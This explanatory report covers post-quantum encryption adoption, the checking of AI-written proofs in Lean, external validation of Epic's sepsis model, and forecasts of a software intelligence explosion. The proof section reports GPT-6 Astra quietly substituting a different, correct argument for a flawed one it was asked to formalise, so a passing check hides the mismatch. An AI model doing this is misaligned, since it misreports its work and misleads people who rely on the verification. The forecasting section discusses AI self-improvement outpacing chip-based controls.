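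Encryption that protects long-term secrets must be replaced even earlier, because somebody can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once a powerful enough quantum computer exists. Computer Weekly's *Noisy quantum hardware could crack RSA-2048 in seven days* describes an industry roadmap in which organisations compare how long their migration will take, how long their data must stay secret and when the threat may arrive. A hospital that needs eight years to replace its encryption, and whose records must stay private for another 20, is already too late if such a computer arrives within 28 years.

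### How browsers changed in two years

Cloudflare, which relays traffic for a large number of websites, measures how many visitors' connections use the new key exchange. It says support among browsers and similar programs grew from under 3% at the start of 2024 to over 60% in February 2026. The latest figure, given in TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), is 57.3% of all requests from July to September 2026, including those from bots, up from 32.0% a year earlier. The lower figure probably doesn't mean adoption has fallen since February, because bots made more than a third of those requests and may be slower to change.

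This is much faster than the 7.5 years that Redwine and Riddle found for software technologies to become widely available. A few companies make most of the world's browsers and update them automatically, so hundreds of millions of people changed their encryption without having to decide to. Cloudflare switched on the new method for every site on its network, so the sites' owners didn't have to decide either.

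The change was also safe to make early. When a browser connects, it lists the methods it supports and the server picks one they share, so old servers can keep using an old method. The new exchange combines ML-KEM with X25519, an established elliptic-curve method, and an eavesdropper has to break both. If someone breaks ML-KEM as suddenly as SIKE was broken, attackers without a quantum computer still can't read the traffic.

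These percentages cover only the connection between the browser and Cloudflare. A request that reaches Cloudflare under the new encryption may continue to the website's own server under the old. Cloudflare tests its customers' servers to find out which encryption methods they support and uses the strongest by default, but the customers have to upgrade the servers themselves. The figures also come from only one company's network and don't cover private networks or most e-mail.

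### Certificates, devices and abandoned keys

When a browser connects to a bank, it also needs a certificate, signed by a trusted organisation, to prove that the server belongs to the bank. Replacing certificates is harder than replacing key exchange but less urgent, because nobody can use a future quantum computer to impersonate a bank in a connection that has already ended.

One problem is the size of the new signatures. Cloudflare Radar's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS238* mentions signatures of 2,420 bytes under one of the new standards, whereas a common elliptic-curve signature takes 64. A connection that needs three of them would carry about 7,000 extra bytes before the page starts to load. Browser makers, website owners and the organisations that issue certificates also have to coordinate, since a browser can't use a new certificate if it doesn't recognise the signature.

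A new signature method doesn't provide protection until people stop accepting the old one. As long as a browser trusts certificates signed with the old method, an attacker with a quantum computer can forge one. Old methods tend to stay in use. Pappalardo and colleagues cite a 2015 scan in which 8.4% of the million most popular web domains still accepted 512-bit keys, which were originally supported because of US export restrictions that the government had relaxed around 2000.

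Many devices can't easily switch to new signatures. A factory controller or a car may check its software updates with a key that the manufacturer fixed in the chip. If the chip has too little memory for the new signatures, someone has to replace the chip. Electronic passports also use elliptic-curve signatures. A government that issues a ten-year passport with an old chip in 2030 will have to decide in 2035 whether to keep trusting it or recall it.

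US federal agencies have to use encryption products that have passed an official testing programme, so they must wait for suppliers to build a product and get it approved before they can install it. Agencies also often run old software that few people understand, and they have to find every place where it uses RSA before they can replace any of it.

Babbush and colleagues count more than 1.7 million bitcoins from early transactions that left their public keys exposed. Many of these coins probably belong to people who have died or lost their passwords. Even if Bitcoin's users adopted new signatures immediately, only an owner with the private key could move old coins to a new address. The remaining users will have to either agree to make the abandoned coins unspendable or leave them for whoever first builds a large enough quantum computer.

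## Validation of AI-written proofs and of a hospital sepsis model

NIST spent eight years choosing and testing replacements for RSA before it published the first standards. Other results reach the public before anyone has checked them properly. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, with computer-checked proofs for fewer than half of the main results. Hundreds of US hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns staff about a life-threatening reaction to infection, before outsiders had tested it adequately.

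A computer can check a suitably written proof in hours, but checking a sepsis warning takes longer because the evidence comes from what happens to patients.

### How people and programs check a proof

A mathematician reviewing a proof checks that each step follows from the ones before it. Papers leave out steps that experts would find routine, so the reviewer has to fill them in. This can take months, and a tired reviewer can miss an error. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. According to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*, the institute won't consider paying until a solution has been published, survived at least two years of scrutiny and won broad acceptance.

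Formal verification involves rewriting a proof in a language strict enough for a program to check, such as Lean. A Lean file contains definitions, the statement of a theorem and its proof. A small program called the kernel accepts each step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The check doesn't depend on the author's reputation or on whether the author understands the proof.

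Lean also lets people write "sorry" in place of a missing step, or add an assumption without proving it. Anyone relying on a Lean proof therefore has to check it for "sorry" and unexpected assumptions, which takes a single command.

### Sixteen years for the Kepler conjecture

Formal verification used to be very slow. In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, completed with help from his student Samuel Ferguson. It combined about 250 pages of argument with computer calculations too long for anyone to check by hand. After four years, the 12 referees were 99% certain that the proof was correct but could not certify all the calculations.

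Hales started a project in 2003 to have computers verify his whole proof. His team finished in August 2014, 16 years after he announced the proof. They used HOL Light and Isabelle, two older systems that work on much the same principle as Lean. People had to write most of the formal proof by hand, along with a good deal of basic mathematics that the systems lacked. AI models can now do much of that writing, and authors can build on a large library of theorems already written in Lean.

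### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether the equations can break down, for example by letting a fluid that starts out moving smoothly reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that they can break down. It said that about 10,000 AI agents had found a proof in 88 hours and that GPT-6 Astra had taken another 17 hours to produce and verify a Lean version.

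The fluid in the proof forms a vortex that gets faster, narrower and longer relative to its width. Its speed can become infinite while its energy stays finite because the fast part keeps shrinking. According to the scaling in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026), each time the vortex becomes ten times narrower, its speed rises slightly more than tenfold and its volume falls almost a thousandfold. Energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, so the vortex's energy falls to roughly a tenth.

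An outside force pushes on the fluid. An infinitely strong force could produce infinite speed, so the difficulty was to do it with a force that stays smooth. The proof starts from a collapsing swirl that nearly satisfies the equations but would need an unbounded force to sustain it. It then adds rapid ripples to the flow. The ripples' velocity averages to zero, but the equations also contain products of velocities, whose averages can be nonzero, just as cos² *x* averages ½ over a full cycle even though cos *x* averages 0. The momentum carried by the ripples cancels the unbounded part of the force. This leaves smaller errors, and repeated corrections reduce them until the remaining force is smooth.

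OpenAI said it would not claim the prize. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* took this as a sign of doubt and questioned whether a proof with an outside force met the official conditions. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes the official problem, which offers four alternatives. The two that OpenAI claims to have proved both allow a force. But *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* points out that most people who mention the problem mean the version without a force.

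People have taken much longer than 17 hours to understand the proof. The written version is 166 pages long, and in September the physicist Gregory Eyink said in Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that he didn't think anyone had completely verified it by hand. Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University then wrote a more readable account in two parts. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, from September, calls OpenAI's work a major advance. Part II, from November, explains the ripples in more than 100 pages.

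Their account is good evidence that experts can follow the argument. They claim no original contribution, but they reorganised some steps, which would be hard to do without understanding them. Still, only two people wrote it, and other mathematicians now have a second long proof to check.

### When the Lean proof differs from the written one

The written proof would be easier to trust if the Lean version were a translation of it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that it isn't. They begin with a much simpler example, the claim that

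*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 ≥ 0 whenever *x* ≥ −1

In one test, GPT-6 Astra was asked to formalize in Lean a flawed proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 ≥ 0 when *x* ≥ −1. The proof factored the left side as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the left side is 1 and the product is −1. The model instead wrote a proof using the correct factorization, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², in which neither factor is negative when *x* ≥ −1. Lean accepted it. The inequality was true, but someone who saw only that the proof had passed might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

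The differences between the written and Lean versions of the Navier–Stokes proof are subtler. One step bounds the derivatives, or rates of change, of one function using derivatives of another. The written version needs four more derivatives of the second function than it bounds of the first, while the Lean version needs five more. In another step, about the fluid's pressure, the two versions reach different bounds by different methods.

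This can happen because the AI model's task is to produce a file that Lean accepts. If a written step is wrong or awkward to formalise, the model can substitute another and still succeed. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof contains a mistake. Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

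The mismatch between the written proof and the Lean proof matters a great deal to a mathematician who wants to use one of the written proof's intermediate results, because Lean may never have checked that result. It hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, even if it could tell whether any given program will eventually stop, which no ordinary program can do. This limit concerns the worst cases, so a careful person may still be able to translate a particular paper correctly.

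### Checking that the theorem is the right one

Lean can't check whether the statement at the top of the file means what its authors say it means. For example, it would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 ends in 7, because there are no even primes greater than 2 and so no exceptions. A similar slip in the assumptions about a fluid could lead to a valid proof about fluids that can't exist.

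People therefore have to read the statement and the definitions it uses, which is usually far less work than reading the proof but requires someone who knows the subject. On 26 October OpenAI announced a result on another Millennium Prize Problem, about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces. The model produced a claimed proof that the theory is mathematically consistent, which is half of the problem. Five outside physicists checked that the Lean file, which has about a million lines, addressed the right question, and declared themselves satisfied on 10 November, 15 days after the announcement, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The committee said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

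On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He published a four-page note and Lean code, and said he didn't yet fully understand the parts Claude had worked out. The mathematician James Maynard was 98% or 99% certain that the proof was correct, according to *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* in the Hindustan Times.

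The same article says that nobody outside the team had yet reported checking that the code stated the real problem, but Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that specialists had certified the proof. The two articles may be describing different checks, since running the code is separate from checking what it states.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also posted a 79-page paper that day on the version of Navier–Stokes without an outside force. Its proof relies on calculated numbers that they had not yet released, so outsiders couldn't check all of it, with or without Lean.

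### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI published the 722 manuscripts on 6 October. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and it sorted the resulting manuscripts into 372 families of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors and promised to record every correction publicly.

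The first errors came to light within a day, when OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One had a wrong plus or minus sign that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more. It says its own audit found the problems, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

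OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%), but experts had barely started reading the set, so this figure isn't an error rate. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found that only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to have errors, possibly serious ones. He told Scientific American that OpenAI should also publish the problems its model failed to solve, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports. Without those failures, nobody can judge how often the model's attempts succeed.

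Poor writing makes the proofs harder to check. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had e-mailed them to him. Another mathematician couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. The release includes claims about several famous questions, such as the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to publish its findings, but the group has not endorsed the results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

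A rough calculation shows how far checking lags behind writing. If each family has one main result, about 216 have no Lean proof. At three hours each, the model needed 648 hours to produce them. Suppose an expert needs two working weeks, or 80 hours, to check one:

216 × 80 = 17,280 hours

That is about nine years of full-time work for one person. The 80-hour figure is invented and may be too low for the hardest results. Many experts can work in parallel, but each can judge only a few subjects and has other work to do. Validation is the bottleneck here, so a faster model would only make the queue longer. Better automatic translation into Lean would shorten it, provided that people still check the statements.

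### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Patients can rarely opt out of hospital software the way a mathematician can decline to use an unchecked proof. Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, can kill within days, and early antibiotics improve the odds of survival. Epic, a US company that makes software for patient records, developed a model to warn staff about sepsis, using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model recalculates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes from details such as vital signs and laboratory results.

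*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) describes the first large independent test of the model, at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The researchers looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and compared the model's scores with which patients had developed sepsis. They counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, a threshold within the range Epic recommended.

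| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases, or 67%. It also flagged 18% of all hospital stays, an average of roughly 22 new patients a day over the study period. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight of them to find one case. After enough false alarms, doctors and nurses may start to ignore correct alerts too.

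The sepsis model added little to what doctors had already noticed. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

Wong and colleagues also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's own documents reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team got 0.63.

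Part of the gap may depend on when the scores were taken. Once doctors suspect sepsis, they order tests and antibiotics, which are added to the patient's record. A model that uses those orders as inputs can score well because they reflect the doctor's suspicion. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested this on about 77,000 hospital stays at Michigan in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. The AUC was 0.87 with scores from the whole stay, but 0.62 with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. A warning would have been most useful before the first order for a blood culture, a standard test for infection, but the AUC for scores from that period was 0.53, barely better than chance.

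Epic objected that the 2021 study had not allowed for the adjustments a hospital should make before using the model. Epic still overhauled the model in 2022, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before use. The poor results from Michigan therefore apply to the original version. But a model trained separately at each hospital needs testing at each one, because a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence of how the model will perform at others.

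### Why missing validation didn't slow it down

The sepsis model was already running at hundreds of US hospitals when Wong and colleagues published their study. Hospitals that used Epic's record system already had the data in the right form and the computers to process it, so they could switch the model on with little extra work. Browser users also got new encryption through software they already had, but by then cryptographers had spent years trying to break it.

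In explaining why people wait before adopting something, Rogers assumes that they want to learn from other users' experience. With the sepsis model, that experience could easily mislead them, because doctors see the correct alerts but get no alert for a patient the model misses. A hospital can learn the model's miss rate only by reviewing all patients' records, including those of patients who were never flagged. The model was also proprietary, so outside researchers could run it only with access to a hospital that had it.

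Because the hospitals didn't wait for outside validation, an unreliable tool spread sooner, and nobody knew how unreliable it was until much later.

### Why outcomes take longer to check than code

Anyone could check the attack on SIKE within minutes by seeing whether it recovered a secret key. There is no such quick test for a claim that sepsis alerts save lives, because researchers need a comparison group without alerts and enough patients to tell a real effect from chance.

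Suppose 15% of sepsis patients die without the software and 13% die with it. A common rule of thumb gives the number of patients needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

16 × 0.14 × 0.86 / 0.02² ≈ 4,800

Here 0.14 is the average death rate, 0.86 is the average survival rate and 0.02 is the difference between the two death rates. The trial would need about 9,600 patients with sepsis across both groups. The Michigan hospitals had about 2,900 cases a year, so a trial there would take more than three years, and faster computers wouldn't shorten the wait for patients to fall ill or recover. Ten similar health systems could enrol enough patients in about four months, but they would first have to agree on a plan and install the software.

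A trial in Saudi Arabia gives a realistic timetable for validating a sepsis alert. Arabi and colleagues (2025), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, studied 60,055 patients on 45 wards in five hospitals. All the wards eventually switched on an electronic alert, but at randomly chosen times, so the team could compare wards with and without it. After adjustment, patients on wards with alerts were 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days. The trial enrolled patients from October 2019 to July 2021, and the results first appeared online in December 2024, more than five years after enrollment began.

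The benefit from the Saudi alert is encouraging for sepsis alerts in general, but it isn't evidence for Epic's model, because the Saudi alert used a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. The benefit also depended on how nurses and doctors responded, so even an accurate model might save nobody on a ward with too few nurses.

Unlike a correct proof, a medical model's validation can also become outdated, because a hospital's patients and routines change. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Michigan hospital had to turn off Epic's model in April 2020 because the arrival of COVID-19 patients set off so many spurious alerts. A successful trial in 2019 wouldn't have predicted this problem.

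### What regulators require

Epic's model spread through US hospitals without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software from regulation as a medical device if it advises doctors and they can independently review the basis for its advice. In September 2022, the FDA clarified in guidance that it regards software as a device if it raises an alarm about a life-threatening condition such as sepsis. In January 2026, it relaxed the guidance for some other software, including certain programs that recommend a single option.

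Developers of such devices generally have to give the FDA evidence that the devices are safe and work as intended. In April 2024 the agency authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, an AI tool that combines blood tests with other patient data. The developers had tested it on 698 patients from hospitals that supplied no data for building it, and reported an AUC of 0.81. Epic's model had no such outside test when hospitals adopted it. But the ImmunoScore test measured how well the tool recognises sepsis, not whether fewer patients die when doctors use it.

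Since January 2025, a separate US rule has required companies that sell federally certified record systems to give hospitals information about the predictive models they supply, including how the models were tested on outside data, if they were. The rule doesn't require such testing. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping the disclosure requirement as part of a wider effort to reduce regulation.

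The European Union classes software that informs diagnosis or treatment as a medical device, usually in a category that needs approval from an independent body. The manufacturer has to supply clinical evidence before selling the software and monitor it afterwards. If each hospital retrains a model on its own patients' data, the evidence from before the sale may not apply to the version doctors use.

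## The argument in forecasts of AI progress

Some forecasters think that AI progress could speed up sharply without any new chip factories, because an AI company that finds a better way to train its own models can use it in its next training run. The company already has the chips and can measure the result itself. A hospital that installs a retrained sepsis model, by contrast, may need a regulator's approval and years of patient data.

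### A feedback loop on existing chips

Eth and Davidson (2025) set out the argument in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research organisation Forethought. They suppose that AI systems can do every task in AI research that a remote worker could do. Better software would then let the same chips run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones, and those researchers would improve the software further. They use the term "software intelligence explosion" for the case where progress keeps getting faster this way with a fixed stock of chips. "Software" here means everything except the hardware, including training data and the tools a model can use.

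The argument depends heavily on premise 3, that copies cost almost nothing. Educating a human researcher takes decades, but a company can copy an AI researcher as soon as it has a spare chip. Training a model also takes much more compute than running it. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that a company able to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, each writing about ten words a second. They expected the number to reach many millions within a few years.

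The number of copies could overstate how much work they do, though. If an AI needs thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

The argument also matters for regulation, because many proposals for controlling AI rely on tracking chips. A government that counted chips could miss a large improvement in what those chips can do.

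### When progress speeds up and when it fizzles out

More AI researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because people find the easy improvements first. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI researcher who writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. Whether the next doubling comes sooner than the first depends on how many papers it takes.

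| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, if the number triples | Months | Papers needed, if it rises by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

If the number of papers triples each time, progress slows down. If it rises by only half, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and an infinite number of doublings would fit into eight months:

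2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8

Real software can't improve forever, so progress would have to slow as it neared some physical limit.

Outside this example, Eth and Davidson measure the returns to software research by *r*, the number of times software doubles in ability or efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of the software takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates if *r* is greater than 1. The table assumes the first doubling takes 30 days.

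| *r* | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 41 days | 55 days | 74 days | 100 days |
| 1 | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| 1.2 | 27 days | 24 days | 21 days | 19 days |
| 3 | 19 days | 12 days | 7.6 days | 4.8 days |

Even the slowing case would bring a 32-fold improvement in about 300 days. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly as fast as AI now improves from better software and more chips combined. An *r* below 1 therefore rules out an explosion but still allows rapid change for a while.

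### Estimates of *r*

To estimate *r*, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. Epoch AI did this for several fields. Its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a common planning method), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. The plausible range for image recognition ran from 0.8 to 2.4, so a fizzle was possible even there. For that estimate, Epoch AI also measured effort by counting researchers, which ignores how good they were.

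Eth and Davidson then adjusted these figures by judgement. They first raised them to a best guess of about 1 to 4, because the estimates left out new abilities and some kinds of efficiency gain. They then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers had always had a growing supply of chips and in this scenario would not. Each adjustment is large enough to change whether the forecast is a fizzle or an explosion.

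### How much progress might fit into a year

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated what would happen after an AI company had automated its research. They assumed that it could replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The simulation drew random values for three uncertain quantities:

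- **The initial speed-up in software progress:** from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.
- ***r*:** from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. It then fell as the software approached its limit.
- **Room for improvement:** the software could become between a million and 10¹⁶ times as efficient before reaching that limit.

| Amount of AI progress | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
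|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

A "year's worth" is a year of recent progress from chips and software together. Davidson and Houlden assume that each contributed half, so three years' worth from software alone means six years of ordinary software progress.

They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say that they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers." Their estimate of the room for improvement is largely guesswork. The simulation could overstate the pace of progress because it assumes that nobody pauses to check whether a new system is safe, or even to understand it. It could also understate the pace because it leaves out any new chips the company might buy. The simulation starts when AI can already do all the research, so these percentages are not forecasts of when an explosion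 might begin.

### Experiments need compute

A company can cheaply copy an AI system that does research, but testing the system's ideas may take a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training of its models, while the other 90% went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model.

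How much this slows an explosion depends on whether thinking can replace testing. Davidson and Houlden combine the two in a standard formula from economics. Leaving out its constants, it is:

research input = *L*^α × *C*^(1 − α)

*L* is the amount of thinking by researchers, *C* is the compute for experiments, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the thinking counts. In this formula, more thinking always increases the research input. For example, if α is 0.5 (an invented value) and compute stays fixed, 100 times as much thinking produces ten times the research input.

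If every idea needs the same number of chip-hours to test and the company's chips are already busy, the company couldn't run more tests even with a hundred times as many ideas. The extra ideas would help only if it got better at choosing which to try. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well researchers and compute can replace each other, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings of that study as inconclusive.

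Eth and Davidson offer several replies. More efficient software reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, so the same chips can run more experiments. AI researchers could also find bugs before a run starts and stop the run once the result is clear. They could work on prompts and tools, which need little training, or test ideas on small models and extrapolate. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

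Training the next model could take months, even if its design was finished in a day. Eth and Davidson answer that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, for example, it could train a model ten times as large in a third of the time. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it.

Cheaper experiments are a good answer if small ones remain informative. Two studies of language-model training give reasons to doubt that they always do.

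### Gains that appear only at large scale

In 2024 Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms had cut the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which algorithms were responsible.

Researchers first changed one component of a small model at a time and measured how much compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. The separate gains, including the one from switching to the modern type of model, multiplied to a 21.7-fold improvement. When the researchers combined the changes, they measured only a 7.9-fold improvement, because the gains partly overlapped.

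They then compared that modern type, the Transformer, with the older LSTM, which reads text in order and keeps a running memory of it. This time they trained models of several sizes. To reach a modest accuracy, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach a higher accuracy, it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the compute that companies used in 2023:

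| Change | Estimated gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Other improvements | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 times | 100% |

The gains multiply, so each change's share of the total is calculated from the logarithm of its gain. The first two changes account for 88% of the total, and both gains depend on scale. The remaining gap between 3,360 and 22,000, a factor of 6.5, could come from better data, untested changes or errors in the extrapolation.

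This is a serious problem for forecasts that assume a fixed supply of chips. A company that had never bought more compute would have missed most of the gain, even if it had adopted every new algorithm the day it was published. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain for a small training run of 10¹⁶ operations. Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, would have brought a 32-fold gain over the same period.

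The second change in the table also shows how small experiments can mislead. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. Researchers later found that the rule was wrong, partly because Kaplan's team had tested models that were too small. The error made little difference at those sizes, but it grew as companies trained larger models.

The same effect makes it hard to tell how fast algorithms are improving. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example. Suppose researchers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018, then only build larger Transformers until 2025. Their algorithms seem to improve every year when measured against LSTMs, even though nobody has changed them since 2018.

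The post also describes a case at a fixed, small scale. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and a recent program called nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. The author, who says he is not an expert, suggests this split:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

If that guess is roughly right, software in Forethought's broad sense improved about 100-fold in seven years, or about one doubling a year, whereas Eth and Davidson assume one every six months. Progress at a fixed scale would be slower than they assume, though still fast, and much of it would depend on better data.

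The scale study has its own weakness: it extrapolates far beyond the models it tested. Its largest Transformer had 29 million weights, while GPT-3 had 6,000 times as many. Researchers have spent years learning to train large Transformers, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The study also doesn't cover later advances, such as training reasoning models.

Cunningham and colleagues raise another possible explanation. Researchers expected to get more chips every year, so they had a reason to look for algorithms that suited larger machines and little reason to look for ones that made the most of a fixed number of chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might find improvements that nobody has looked for. The past record can't show whether they would, because the supply grew throughout it.

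### Optimizers whose advantage shrinks

Some improvements instead help small models more than large ones. An optimizer is the rule a training program uses to adjust a model's weights in response to its errors. Most companies use one called AdamW, although inventors of newer optimizers have often claimed that theirs train models up to twice as fast.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that many of these comparisons were unfair. Several had run AdamW with training settings from the GPT-3 paper. Changing only the learning rate in those settings made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights. A researcher who carefully tuned a new optimizer but not AdamW could therefore report a doubling in speed that came only from the tuning.

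Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten alternatives with equal care and measured how much text AdamW needed to match each alternative. A speed-up of 1.4 means that AdamW needed 40% more text than the alternative. The best alternatives reached about 1.4 on models with 0.1 billion weights, but only 1.1 on models with 1.2 billion. They predicted from this trend that Muon, one of the best alternatives, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights with a standard amount of training text.

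That prediction does not settle how well Muon works, because the team tested no model with more than 1.2 billion weights. For some optimizers the advantage grew with the amount of training text, and companies often train on far more than the standard amount. Moonshot also used a version of Muon to train its large model Kimi K2. Another study, by Semenov and colleagues, ranked the optimizers differently, perhaps because it updated the weights after smaller batches of text.

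The results still weaken two of Eth and Davidson's replies. A company that tries a thousand ideas on small models may keep some that stop helping at full size and discard others that would have helped only at full size. Stopping experiments early can also mislead, because Wen and colleagues saw the ranking of optimizers change late in training. AI researchers could learn to correct for these effects, but they would probably need some large training runs to do so.

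### Usable software and adopted software

Other critics accept that AI may improve quickly but doubt that people will use it so soon. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that software, although it costs nothing to copy, typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, because some firms wait and others don't want to change how they work. He thinks reshaping an economy takes more than 50 years of widespread use.

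His main software example is Linux, the free operating system. Development began in 1991, and within five years every computer science graduate student had heard of it. Microsoft adopted it only in 2012, and it now runs billions of mobile devices and most web servers.

Brooks chose his examples himself, so his figure of 20 years is a rule of thumb. Browser makers got new encryption to most of their users in about two years, although those users didn't have to change how they worked. When a reader suggested that such periods might be getting shorter, Brooks replied that people always think their own time is different, which is a fair warning but not evidence that the periods have stayed the same.

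In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also treat adoption as a separate and slower process. Software development provides some evidence of the gap. In September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, which suggests that coding was not the main bottleneck.

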